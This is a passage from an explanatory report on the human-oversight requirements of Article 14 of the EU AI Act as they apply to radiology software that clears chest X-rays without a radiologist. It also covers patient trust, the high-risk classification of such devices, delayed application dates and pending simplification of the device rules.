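Patients may care about more than accuracy. Kottler told Orenstein that patients don't want AI systems to carry out their health care autonomously, but she gave no survey figures. The surveys in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* were of professionals, not patients. In one, 37% of 1,041 radiologists and trainees said a lack of trust in AI among the people involved was an obstacle to using it.

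A patient survey would need to describe the choice precisely. Someone who rejects care by AI in general might accept a same-day automatic clearance, or accept one only if a radiologist audits some of the results. Their answer could also change if they knew how many cancers the software and the radiologists each miss.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. Developers can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the organization using it, such as a hospital, to take.

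The people responsible for oversight must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

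Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention deferral, so how it applies to software that clears cases alone is open to interpretation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It has no similar rule for medical devices, which suggests that the law doesn't generally require a person to review every case.

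Reviewing only the deferred cases would probably still not be enough. Those cases show very little about errors among the cleared ones, so reviewers could not properly monitor the system for unexpected performance. They would also struggle to reverse a clearance if the software sent the result straight to the patient and no radiologist could open the case.

A hospital would have a stronger argument if its staff audited a random sample, could open any cleared case and reverse the result, and had the authority to stop the system. Whether that is enough would depend on what "appropriate and proportionate" means for a disease as serious as cancer. National rules can be stricter, as in Britain, where a person must sign off every X-ray report.

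A hospital could also meet the wording without gaining much protection. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a specialist named Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The clinicians' omissions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also suggest that making people aware of a risk may not change how they act.

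Most AI medical devices count as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a device is high-risk when an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale, as happens with most diagnostic imaging software. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may be exempt. ChestLink is not in that group because it has a Class IIb certificate.

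Article 14 applies to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, because a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, which the Act lists separately, it applies from 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* both give these dates.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Developers therefore have no official standard for how people should oversee a system that clears cases on its own.

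Article 14 may also come to apply only partly to medical devices. The amendment lets the European Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act where the rules on medical devices already impose equivalent ones. In December 2025, the Commission proposed going further by making the device rules the main law for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules.
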